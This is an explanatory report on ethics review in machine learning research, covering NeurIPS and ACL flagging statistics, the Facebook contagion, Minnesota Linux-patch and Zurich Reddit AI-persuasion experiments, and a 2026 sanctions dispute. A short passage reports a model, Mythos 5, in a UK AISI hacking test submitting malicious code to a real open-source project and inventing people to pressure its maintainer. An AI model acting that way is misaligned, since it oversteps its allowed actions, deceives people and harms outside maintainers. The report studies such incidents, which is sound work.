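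Staged release influenced later discussion more than practice. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profits, recommended that researchers disclose the risks of their work and that conferences review them. But OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, which it built in 2020, and never released the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Many other developers released theirs all at once. In February 2023 Meta tried giving the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week. American officials had faced a similar problem with the flu papers, because they could not easily share them with everyone who needed them while keeping them from everyone else.

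### Why review at publication comes too late

Fouchier's and Kawaoka's viruses existed before any editor saw a paper about them, so a laboratory accident could have released one even if both journals had refused to publish. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year, but the two teams had already finished the work that caused the alarm. OpenAI likewise made its decision after it had trained GPT-2. Training that model was probably safe, but someone could steal a more dangerous one, or the company could misuse it, before anyone wrote a paper.

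A journal could still influence the next experiment by announcing what it would refuse, as with tainted research. But scientists often can't tell beforehand how dangerous a result will be, and an editor's judgement may change, as the biosecurity board's did within four months. A funder can examine the plan and withhold the money before anyone makes the virus. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review before funding such work. That review covered only research funded by the Department of Health and Human Services, so a company using its own money could start without it.

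## How does ethics review at machine learning conferences work?

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at annual conferences, which referee and print full papers much as journals do. One of the largest is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which accepted 5,290 of its 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to a NeurIPS fact sheet (2025). Its organisers can reject a paper for ethical reasons alone, but they rarely do. In 2021, the year with the fullest figures, they rejected one of 9,122 main-track papers on ethical grounds and made eight acceptances conditional on changes. In most other cases, the ethics reviewers only suggested that the authors write more about the risks of their work.

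### A paper's route through NeurIPS

Suppose a team has written a program that detects depression from people's voices and has tested it on volunteers. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook requires the team to attach a completed checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact to the paper. Reviewers don't normally reject a paper for a "no" answer, and they should reward authors who are frank about possible harm. The team must also have followed the conference's Code of Ethics, which requires fair pay for participants and whatever review the team's institution demands for research on people. Anyone who creates a dataset about real people should get those people's consent or explain why that was impossible.

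Ordinary reviewers, whose main job is to judge the technical work, then read the paper. If one of them sees a serious ethical problem and wants an expert's opinion, they can raise an ethics flag by ticking one of eight categories on the review form, from improper research on human subjects to environmental impact. They should flag only a concern that would justify rejection if true. When the problem is already obvious, they skip the ethics review and tell the area chair, the researcher who oversees the paper's reviews. One of the handbook's examples of an obvious problem is a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal.

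A flagged paper goes to volunteer ethics reviewers. In 2026, they each took up to five papers and had two weeks in July for most of the work. They comment on the risks and suggest changes. Unlike an ethics committee, they read a finished paper and cannot stop a study. They also have trouble checking whether a committee approved the study. Medical journals ask for the committee's name and a reference number, but NeurIPS hides authors' identities from reviewers, so an ethics reviewer may not be able to tell from the submission which university's committee to ask.

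The authors can read the ethics reviews and reply. The programme committee, made up of the ordinary reviewers, the area chairs and the programme chairs who run the selection, then decides. NeurIPS (2026) tells prospective ethics reviewers that the committee may reject work that has "grossly violated" the Code. The programme chairs can reject such a paper however good the science is. NeurIPS also says that authors in past cases received guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. The chairs have also accepted papers on condition that the authors make stated changes before the final version is due.

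NeurIPS can reopen a paper's ethics review after publication. The penalties include withdrawing the paper's published status, informing the authors' institutions and imposing sanctions at future conferences. But authors may post a preprint before or during review, so the paper could have been on arXiv for months by the time an ethics reviewer sees it. If the conference then rejected the paper, it would be withholding its endorsement, but people could still read the preprint.

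### From the impact statement to the Code of Ethics

In 2018 Brent Hecht and other computer scientists proposed requiring authors to discuss the harms of their work as well as its benefits, according to Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*. NeurIPS adopted the idea in 2020, requiring a "broader impact" statement in every paper. It also tried out ethics review, with an adviser and 22 ethics reviewers who assessed only papers that had been flagged and had strong technical reviews. Thirteen of the 9,467 submissions qualified. The first figure comes from the organisers' account, quoted by the blog Computational Complexity (2021), and the second from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

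The NeurIPS 2020 call for papers, quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, allowed rejection on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", and VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) reports four such rejections. Liu and colleagues, however, write that papers could be rejected on ethical grounds alone only from 2021. The accounts probably differ because in 2020 a paper could be rejected for an ethical problem in the research, but not for a poor impact statement alone.

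In 2021, the programme chairs dropped the compulsory statement and introduced the checklist. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) announced the change. NeurIPS (2021) also published ethics guidelines, with questions about personal information and bias in datasets. Ethics reviewers now looked at every flagged paper, including those that would be rejected on technical grounds anyway. The organisers described ethics review as "educational, not prohibitive", and wanted it to teach authors as well as filter papers.

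A draft Code of Ethics followed in 2022, and NeurIPS published the full Code before reviewing began in 2023. The current version prohibits a few things outright, such as research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Most of the Code lists things researchers should consider or communicate, which gives the chairs few clear grounds for rejection. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* already limited rejection to gross violations and left the decision to area chairs, so the 2026 rules changed little of substance.

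### What happened to flagged papers in 2021

Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) ran the ethics review at NeurIPS that year and report the results in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. They recruited 105 ethics reviewers. Ordinary reviewers flagged 265 main-track papers, or 2.9 per cent of submissions. They flagged 30 of these for poor research practice, which included missing approval from an ethics committee.

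All eight conditionally accepted papers eventually got in. The one rejection happened because the authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. A journal might have given them another six months. A separate track for datasets and benchmarks joined the process late, and its organisers rejected one of ten flagged papers partly for ethical reasons.

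Sixteen per cent of flagged papers were accepted, compared with 25.6 per cent of all submissions. Some ordinary reviewers had misused the flag on papers they disliked for other reasons, such as badly presented results. Those papers were less likely to be accepted anyway, so the gap doesn't show that ethics reviewers were informally getting papers rejected.

In 14 of the 96 ethics reviews that Liu and colleagues read, the reviewer treated the problem as one that affected a whole field or type of research. Some of these reviewers still pressed the authors to do more, but others gave the problem's prevalence as a reason not to reject the paper. One was worried about a paper's use of two very large image collections, but noted that other researchers already used them and thought it wrong to hold "a single set of authors" responsible. This reasoning is fair to the authors, who would otherwise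 lose a publication over something their competitors do freely, but if every reviewer followed it, no paper would be rejected for a practice once that practice became common.

### How consistently reviewers raise flags

A 2021 experiment at NeurIPS gives authors who are thinking of ignoring the rules a rough idea of how likely they are to be flagged. According to NeurIPS's account, the organisers picked a tenth of submissions at random, recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each, and split them into two groups that worked on separate copies. Bengio and colleagues compared the flags on 882 of these papers. One group of reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both.

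If both groups had raised their flags at random, the expected overlap would have been

882 × (23/882) × (22/882) = 23 × 22/882 ≈ 0.6

An overlap of three or more papers would happen by chance about one time in fifty, so reviewers were probably responding to something in the papers. But they were still very inconsistent. When one group flagged a paper, the other did too only about 13 per cent of the time.

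The same numbers give a crude estimate of how many papers could have attracted a flag. Suppose there were N such papers and each group had the same chance c of flagging any one of them. Then Nc, the expected number of flags per group, is about 22.5, and Nc², the expected overlap, is about 3. This makes c about 0.13 and N about 169, or nearly a fifth of the sample. The estimate is unreliable because the overlap is only three papers, and many of the flags were mistaken, so the result does not mean that a fifth of the papers were unethical.

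In the first section's model, the academic breaks even when the chance of detection is 62.5 per cent. At 13 per cent, the expected return is 1 + 0.87 × 10 + 0.13 × 2, or about 10, compared with the 6 needed to break even. Even 13 per cent overstates the risk, because a flag seldom leads to rejection. A shocking experiment would presumably be more likely to be noticed, but 97 per cent of the papers flagged in 2021 were flagged by only one reviewer.

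The ethics reviewers agreed with each other more often, though not reliably. Among papers with two ethics reviews, the percentages in Bengio and colleagues' account work out as follows:

| Is there an ethical issue? | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Both reviewers said yes | 39% |
| Both reviewers said no | 35% |
| The reviewers disagreed | 26% |

They agreed on 74 per cent of papers, compared with about half if they had guessed at the same rates. They disagreed more often about whether authors had dealt with the issue adequately, giving conflicting answers on about 35 per cent of papers.

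Late in the process, the chairs also found problems that ordinary reviewers had missed by searching the submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for topics such as face generation and surveillance. They recommended that future chairs run such searches systematically, so that catching a problem would depend less on who reviewed the paper.

### Flags from 2022 to 2025

In 2022 the NeurIPS ethics chairs invited 328 people to review and 128 agreed. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. Ordinary reviewers had ticked no specific category for 115 of the 419, so the chairs checked those by hand and found no apparent problem in 103 of them. A larger share of the papers in the datasets track had real problems. Of the 81 flagged there, 31 had confirmed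 issues, and four of those were serious enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

NeurIPS (2023) gave different figures for 2022, with 362 flags in the main track and 112 in the datasets track. The new total for 2022 was 474 rather than 500, but the datasets figure was higher, so a single correction such as removing duplicates cannot account for the difference. The table uses the later figures because they come with comparable ones for 2023. The row for 2021 covers only the main track.

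| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Share flagged | Ethics reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 105 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% | 128 |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | 396 |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | 377 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | Not given | Not given | 641 |

NeurIPS took the lower rate of flagged papers in 2023 as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. It was particularly pleased with the datasets track, where the rate fell from 25 to 11 per cent. But NeurIPS (2024) reported that the overall rate had risen to 5.5 per cent. The datasets track had nearly doubled in size, but if each track had kept its 2023 rate, that growth would have brought the overall rate only to about 4 per cent. Reviewers may have become more alert or submissions worse, but the number of flags can't show which.

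NeurIPS says that in 2023 reviewers raised concerns about discrimination and bias at nearly three times the 2022 rate, but it calculated the 2023 percentages by dividing that year's counts by the 2022 total. Using the 2023 total, the share of flagged main-track papers with this concern rose about 2.4-fold, from 13 to 31 per cent. The 2023 form also required reviewers to name at least one area of concern, whereas 80 of the papers flagged in 2022 had none, so some of the increase may come from reviewers filling in the form more completely.

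### Why NeurIPS does not require committee approval

Questions about ethics committees came up several times in 2022, in both tracks. Luccioni and colleagues did not make committee approval compulsory because access to committees "varies greatly between countries". A strict rule would have excluded researchers without a committee, even if their study was harmless. Luccioni and colleagues also opposed strictness more generally because they thought the conference should educate authors about harm and avoid penalising them for valuable technical work.

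Unlike the ICMJE, NeurIPS makes an exception for authors without a local ethics committee. Authors must use their institution's formal review process if it has one. If it doesn't, under the 2026 Code they may use an "equivalent informal process", such as a review by their peers or an internal ethics review. Under the 2023 guidelines, authors should say which kind of process they used and, if it was informal, how they protected the participants.

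An informal review may be enough for a study in which paid workers label photographs of furniture. It would be much less reassuring for a study that tests a chatbot on suicidal patients, because the researchers' colleagues are not independent in the way the Declaration of Helsinki requires. The rule also treats a student at a university with no ethics committee the same as a wealthy company that has never set one up. Because submissions are anonymous, an ethics reviewer may not be able to tell which of the two wrote the paper.

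NeurIPS applies a stricter standard to its own research. An institutional review board approves every experiment its organisers run on the review process, such as one planned for 2026 in which reviewers may use a language model for some papers but not others.

Ethics reviewers sometimes ask about approval. In 21 of the 96 reviews that Liu and colleagues studied, the reviewer raised a breach of conference policy, often missing information about committee approval. One reviewer wanted more detail about a paper that used data from experiments on monkeys. Its authors had stated that the work followed a protocol approved by local authorities, but had answered "not applicable" to the checklist's question about committee approval. Another reviewer complained that a paper on human subjects did not mention any oversight board.

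### Datasets that researchers have withdrawn

Researchers sometimes withdraw a dataset for ethical reasons after many others have downloaded it. In 2021, the NeurIPS chairs found submissions that used Duke MTMC (surveillance video), Celeb-1M (faces) and Tiny Images (80 million small pictures). The creators of all three datasets had discouraged their use. Copies still circulate, and researchers have a practical reason to keep using them, since the easiest way to compare a new method with an old one is to test both on the same data. One team told its ethics reviewer that it had used Tiny Images "simply because" a paper at another leading conference had done so, and agreed to switch to a different dataset.

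In 2022, NeurIPS added a list of withdrawn datasets to its guidance so that authors and reviewers could check whether a paper used one. Under the current Code of Ethics, authors may use these datasets only to audit or criticise them.

This is probably the NeurIPS ethics rule most like trial registration. A chair can search thousands of papers for a dataset's name in minutes, much as a medical editor can look up a registration date. Complying takes more work than registering a trial, since authors may have to repeat their experiments. But they can often do that even after a reviewer objects, whereas researchers who experimented on people without approval cannot get it afterward. A search will still miss authors who rename a dataset or use another one derived from it.

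### Rules at other conferences

The three leading general machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, all allow papers to be rejected on ethical grounds, as does USENIX Security, a major computer security conference. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs conferences on language processing, goes further than NeurIPS in one respect. Its *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* encourages ordinary reviewers and area chairs to reject papers over ethical concerns themselves, rather than hold back because specialist ethics reviewers exist.

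The ACL also tries to prevent reviewers from imposing their own country's rules. Its example of a bad objection is "There is no documentation of IRB approval", because "IRB" is a term from American regulation. An ethics reviewer may instead ask whether the authors worked with an ethics review board, especially if the study involved something as risky as medical care. Reviewers also should not judge annotators' pay by the British minimum wage. The ACL suggests sending a paper to ethics reviewers in another country, in case the reviewers' own institutions or governments put pressure on them.

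Reviewers at language-processing conferences have flagged papers more often than NeurIPS reviewers. At the 2021 conference of the ACL's North American chapter, reviewers sent 143 of 1,797 main-track papers, or 8 per cent, to the ethics committee, according to NAACL. The following year, the chapter required a responsible research checklist for publication, according to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*. A large share of flags prove unnecessary. For the main ACL conference in 2024, reviewers flagged 391 papers and the ethics chairs decided that 75 needed a full review, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024).

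ACL authors first send a paper to a shared pool of reviewers. Once they have the reviews, they choose a conference and "commit" the paper to it. The 2024 figures therefore show what authors did after an unfavourable ethics review:

| Result of ethics review | Papers | Committed to ACL 2024 | Accepted there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor issues | 24 | 19 | 12 |
| Serious issues | 26 | 7 | 3 |
| Rejection recommended | 4 | 1 | 0 |

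Authors committed most of the papers with minor issues but only about a quarter of those with serious ones. Some who did not commit their papers may have accepted the criticism and started revising. Others may have also had poor technical reviews, or taken the paper to a different conference. The ACL's figures don't cover what happened to the papers afterwards, so three of the four that the ethics reviewers wanted to reject could since have appeared elsewhere.

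### What statements and checklists changed

NeurIPS required impact statements in 2020 but not in 2021, and most authors stopped writing them. Liu and colleagues found a discussion of societal impact in 768 of the papers accepted in 2021, or 32.9 per cent. The statements were also a little shorter, with a median of 113 words in the body of the paper, compared with 136 in 2020.

Few of the statements described any change to the research. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231. Authors often blamed possible harm on malicious users or biased data, or left the problem to whoever applied the method. In 18 statements, they wrote that theoretical work had no societal impact. Authors proposed a way to reduce harm in 26 statements and had carried one out in five. One of these five teams was worried about the energy needed to train large models and had designed a method that needed much less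 computation. Liu and colleagues suggest that writing such statements could backfire, because authors who keep explaining that the harm is outside their control may come to believe it.

Ethics reviews had more effect on the papers, though mostly on the wording. Reviewers recommended adding material in two thirds of the 96 reviews and removing material in only six. In one of those six, the reviewer asked the authors to drop an experiment that predicted how attractive people were. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and whenever the reviewer had made suggestions, they were willing to adopt at least some of them. But while the sample includes every accepted paper with an ethics review, it leaves out 215 rejected papers whose authors did not choose to publish their reviews. Across all the 2021 ethics reviews, authors replied to 31 per cent. Nobody checked that authors kept their promises unless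 the acceptance was conditional.

Newer tools may help authors complete the checklist properly. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) describe a language model that compares a paper with the NeurIPS checklist, and report a trial on 234 papers. Authors volunteered for the trial, so it can't show how the tool would work on someone who wants to hide a problem. Such a tool also reads only what the authors have written, so it couldn't detect that they had left out an experiment on people.

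A statement or checklist can change little if researchers first think about it a week before the deadline. Liu and colleagues recommend considering societal impact at the start of a project, while the research question is still open. NeurIPS may have encouraged some institutions to do this. According to Luccioni and colleagues, Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford all cited the conference's process as an impetus for starting internal ethics reviews that play a part in approving projects. Such a review can stop an experiment before it begins, which no conference can do. But the evidence is one sentence from the people who ran the NeurIPS process, and they do not mention any project that these institutions changed or abandoned as a result.

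## What happened when unreviewed experiments on internet users and programmers came up for publication?

Conference ethics reviewers mostly deal with problems like a withdrawn dataset or a missing statement. Three experiments on people who did not know they were taking part were harder to put right, and all three were over by the time anybody complained. The subjects were Facebook users, the programmers who maintain Linux, and members of a debating forum on Reddit. A journal published the Facebook study and then warned readers about it. A leading security conference accepted the Linux paper, whose authors later withdrew it under pressure. The Reddit researchers gave up on publishing within days of a public outcry.

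### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the number of emotional posts that 689,003 users saw from their friends. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two Cornell University researchers, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, wanted to know whether moods spread between people who only read each other's posts. They reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014).

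Facebook's News Feed already filtered friends' posts because there were too many to show. For the experiment, software marked a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one such word from a standard list. Some users then saw fewer positive posts, and others saw fewer negative ones. Each post of the targeted kind had a 10 to 90 per cent chance, depending on the user, of being left out when that person loaded the feed. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random.

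The effects were tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, or one fewer in roughly 25 posts of average length. Their use of negative words rose by four in ten thousand. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations, which Facebook could detect only because its sample was so large. We can't tell from these averages whether the change affected some people, such as those who were already depressed, much more than others.

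Nobody asked the users for consent. The authors relied on Facebook's Data Use Policy, which everyone accepts when opening an account. They told the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which published the paper, that Cornell's review board had decided the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Cornell later confirmed this. But according to Retraction Watch, the paper's editor, Susan Fiske, said the authors' revision letter had claimed Cornell's approval for a "pre-existing dataset". That description seems inconsistent with the paper, which credits all three authors with designing the research. If the Cornell authors helped design it, they were involved before the data existed.

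American law required no more than this. As a private company, Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule, the regulations on human research that US federal departments share. The rule also did not stop the Cornell researchers from using data that Facebook had collected. According to an article on the medical site KevinMD (2014), the rule covers only work designed to produce generalizable knowledge, so a test purely for Facebook's own use would not normally count as research. On this view, Facebook got into trouble because it published, which gives a company a reason not to publish its next experiment.

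PNAS could have held the paper to a stricter standard than the law did, since its own policy requires adherence to the Common Rule. Its editors relied on what the authors had told them and accepted the paper, which appeared in June 2014. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* describes an enormous outcry, in which people complained mainly that users had agreed only to the terms of service and that no third party had meaningfully reviewed the study. Some critics wanted PNAS to retract the paper, according to Relias Media's *Special Report*.

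PNAS kept the paper in the journal but published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* in its 22 July issue. In it, the editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's methods "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

Facebook and Kramer both apologised, and one of the researchers received hundreds of emails from worried members of the public. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) note in *Unexpected expectations* that the reaction surprised the researchers, the journal and Facebook. If so, the threat of refusal could not have deterred the researchers, because they did not think an editor would refuse their work.

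### Flawed patches for Linux

In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, tested whether strangers could get harmful code accepted into the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Outsiders can propose changes to the kernel, called patches, and its maintainers decide which to accept. Wu and Lu designed small patches that fixed a minor bug but introduced a hidden security flaw, and called them "hypocrite commits". They submitted the patches in August under false identities, according to a report by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which the developer Pavel Machek (2021) quoted in an email to the kernel's mailing list.

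The maintainers received five patches from two anonymous Gmail addresses. Three were flawed, one was sound, and one was unrelated to the study and sent by accident. The maintainers accepted the sound patch and rejected the three flawed ones, though not necessarily because they had noticed the flaws. These details come from a statement by the programme committee of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P, 2021), where the authors had submitted their paper.

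Wu and Lu did not consult their university's review board before running the study or when submitting the paper. All four of the conference's reviewers recommended acceptance, and their scores put the paper in the top 5 per cent of submissions. One committee member briefly raised a possible ethical problem in a review, but nobody followed it up. Because the reviewers agreed, the committee did not discuss the paper at its online meeting.

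The authors tweeted the abstract in November 2020, after the conference had accepted the paper, and several people objected that the study had experimented on human subjects. The chairs then asked the authors to consult their review board. The board decided the study was not human-subjects research, and the chairs kept the paper in the programme. When the committee read the board's documents months later, it concluded that the authors had given the board too little detail. The chairs also admitted they were wrong to offer the authors a late review, since researchers should get a board's decision before they begin.

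In April 2021 another project by the same group revived the argument. Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List* reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading kernel developer, banned the whole university from contributing after receiving what he called "obviously-incorrect patches". The computer science department learned the details on 21 April and suspended the research the same day, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021). A group of security engineers and academics, including Linderud and Torres-Arias, wrote an open letter asking the conference to reconsider its acceptance of the paper.

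The Linux Foundation wanted the paper withdrawn too. According to The Cyber Post, it did not mind the material staying online but insisted that there should be "no research credit for such works". Caplan had suggested much the same for the Nazi data. The idea suited this case well because the description of the trick was already public and might help maintainers.

The whole programme committee now investigated, with more than 170 recorded exchanges between members. They judged the paper by the Menlo Report (2012), which adapts the principles of American medical research ethics to computing. They could not agree on whether the maintainers counted as human subjects, but they had no doubt that the study had violated people's autonomy. They thought a controlled experiment on a simulated software project would have been at least as informative and much less risky. They also found that the paper's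 account of the patches was misleading in places and that the evidence did not support its main claims, so the original reviewers had missed scientific faults as well as ethical ones.

The chairs were planning a vote on retraction when Wu and Lu withdrew the paper. They and a colleague apologised to the kernel developers.

For 2022 the conference set up a standing ethics committee that could reject a paper regardless of its technical merit. Authors would tick a box if their research involved human subjects, and reviewers could raise an ethics flag. Approval from a review board would not exempt a paper from this scrutiny, partly because such boards may know nothing about problems specific to computer security, such as when to reveal a vulnerability. Under these rules, the concern that a committee member had mentioned in passing would probably have gone to people whose job was to pursue it,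 but only after the maintainers had received the patches.

*Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) suggests that the case helped draw security researchers' attention to ethics. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, mention it alongside an earlier dispute over measuring internet censorship in repressive countries. Even so, the committee of a 2023 security conference run by USENIX accepted a paper after major revisions, and attached a statement that some of its experiments "raise significant ethical concerns".

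### AI-written arguments on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on the Reddit forum r/changemyview to see how persuasive the replies were. Members of the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta". The forum had 3.8 million members in 2025, and its rules ban undisclosed AI.

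Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, report that language models wrote sixteen possible replies to a Reddit post, another model chose the best, and the experimenters published it after a random delay. Some replies were tailored to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their earlier posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for that model, in which the experimenters falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

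The accounts also made up personal histories. One posed as a victim of rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers started with 34 accounts, but Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them within two weeks, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). The moderators said the accounts posted about 1,700 comments in total. *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025) reports that the researchers found the AI three to six times as successful as people at changing minds.

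Unlike the Minnesota researchers, this team went to an ethics committee first. In April 2024 a faculty committee at Zurich reviewed the Reddit study as one of four in a larger project. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee's opinions were only recommendations, so the researchers could go ahead regardless. They told neither the forum's members nor its moderators, and knowingly broke the ban on undisclosed AI. They later said that the committee had approved their approach and accepted that asking for consent beforehand was impractical.

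After the review, the researchers also switched from the planned arguments based on people's values to personalised ones without asking the committee again, according to the forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*. Any approval they had therefore may not have covered what they did.

The researchers told the moderators about the study on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to advise against publication and try to prevent it. They argued that publication would encourage others to experiment on online communities, and that "non-publication of findings is a reasonable consequence". Angell had made the same argument about medical research in 1990. The university replied that the ethics commission had no legal power to stop publication. The university also thought suppressing the study would be disproportionate, because the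 insights were important and the risks minimal. It had already given the principal investigator a formal warning.

The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. By 30 April the university had said that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. The researchers removed public access to their draft, but Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) links to a copy the site had saved. No journal or conference is known to have considered the paper.

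It is hard to tell whether the legal threat or the public anger did more to change the researchers' minds. They had also asked to remain anonymous, which Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* attributes to fear of reprisals. An anonymous paper would have been almost useless to them, since they could hardly list it on a CV without revealing who they were.

The university promised stricter reviews and said its committee would consult online communities before future experiments. It also began an internal investigation, whose result does not appear to be public. The university told Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had started the Reddit study after leaving the university in September 2024. If that is right, a formal warning from the university may have had little effect.

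Some of the material reached the literature anyway. Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them. In 43 per cent, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own. But the archive does not record which model or method produced each comment, so scientists lost the chance to compare personalised replies with the rest when the researchers gave up on their paper.

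Researchers could learn about AI persuasion in other ways. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without experimenting on its members. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) used volunteers who gave informed consent at the start, knowing that they might see persuasive information. The research offices at Yale and Columbia deemed that study exempt. People who have been warned may behave differently from those who suspect nothing, as the Zurich team would object. That is a reason to interpret the results cautiously, but it doesn't justify inventing a rape victim to argue with strangers.

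### Who objected, and who gave way

| Experiment | When it ran | First public objections | Who objected | Fate of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | January 2012 | June 2014, after publication | Researchers and journalists | Still published, with an expression of concern |
| Linux | August 2020 | November 2020, after acceptance | People who saw the abstract on Twitter | Authors withdrew it |
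| Reddit | November 2024 to March 2025 | April 2025, when it was a draft | The forum's moderators | Researchers chose not to publish |

University committees had some contact with all three projects but stopped none of them. Cornell's board considered the Facebook study outside its programme, Minnesota's saw the Linux study too late, and Zurich's could only give advice. Outsiders raised the alarm, and they did so sooner when the subjects belonged to an organised community. Kernel developers and Reddit moderators could ban people and speak for a group. Facebook's users had no such representatives and no way to notice that a friend's cheerful post was missing.

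The researchers disclosed these experiments themselves, by publishing a paper, tweeting an abstract or writing to the moderators. Academic habits helped expose the experiments, much as He Jiankui's wish to publish led him to register his trial. A company that tests its product on users and tells nobody may never face a complaint.

Pressure worked best on people with academic careers. Wu and Lu depended on their university, which had suspended their research, and the conference was about to vote on their paper. The Zurich team faced a formal warning and legal demands. In the model, neither team had much to gain apart from v, the value of publishing in a recognised venue. Facebook described its experiment as one of the tests it continually ran to make the News Feed more engaging. It could use the result whether or not PNAS published it, so w alone might have covered the small cost of the experiment.

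The comparison is imperfect because PNAS never tried to retract the Facebook paper and two of its authors were academics. The academics in the other cases also faced more than the loss of a publication. The kernel developers' ban hurt everyone at the University of Minnesota who worked on Linux, and it came before the conference began its full investigation.

### The UK AI Security Institute's disclosure

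In July 2026, an AI model did something much like the Minnesota experiment without anyone having planned it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of several models with internet access. Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed on 28 July and ended the test within an hour. The institute notified the people affected and published its *Incident Report* a week later. In October it posted a follow-up by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) the same day. A preprint of the AISI follow-up came out in November. No journal or conference prompted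 these disclosures. The incident report doesn't mention an ethics committee either, although AISI has a Research Assurance Board, which approved a study with human volunteers, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The institute was testing software, and probably nobody thought of the maintainer as a possible research subject.

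## Who decides the rules when a conference serves rival countries?

A conference can set terms for authors in any country, but its organisers must obey their own country's law. Authors' governments can also influence those terms, because they can decide whether the conference's papers count towards a researcher's career. NeurIPS faced both constraints in March 2026. Its organisers appeared to ban papers from Chinese companies under American sanctions, Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott, and the organisers apologised four days after publishing the rule. The dispute concerned sanctions rather than research ethics, but an ethics rule would depend on the same authors, employers and governments.

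### The sanctions rule of March 2026

The NeurIPS Foundation, which runs the conference, is a non-profit corporation in California. American law forbids it to provide services to Specially Designated Nationals, people and organisations on a US Treasury list often used against militants and drug traffickers. Under NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* policy, services include peer review, editing and publishing. Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS had previously barred only papers from entities on the Treasury list.

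On 23 March the organisers published a handbook for the 2026 conference that linked to a much broader sanctions database. The Wire China reports that the database covered dozens of Chinese entities, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, and that the rule in effect shut out Huawei and SenseTime too. The rule also seemed to apply to these companies' collaborators, so a university scientist could have had a paper excluded because of a co-author's employer.

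The China Computer Federation, a professional body for computer scientists, objected on 25 March. It asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers or provide academic services to NeurIPS, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The same article reports that two Tencent researchers declined senior roles. The federation also threatened to blacklist NeurIPS, Chow reports in *The China Computer Federation calls for a boycott of AI conference NeurIPS*. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) lists the Chinese Association of Automation among the groups that joined the call.

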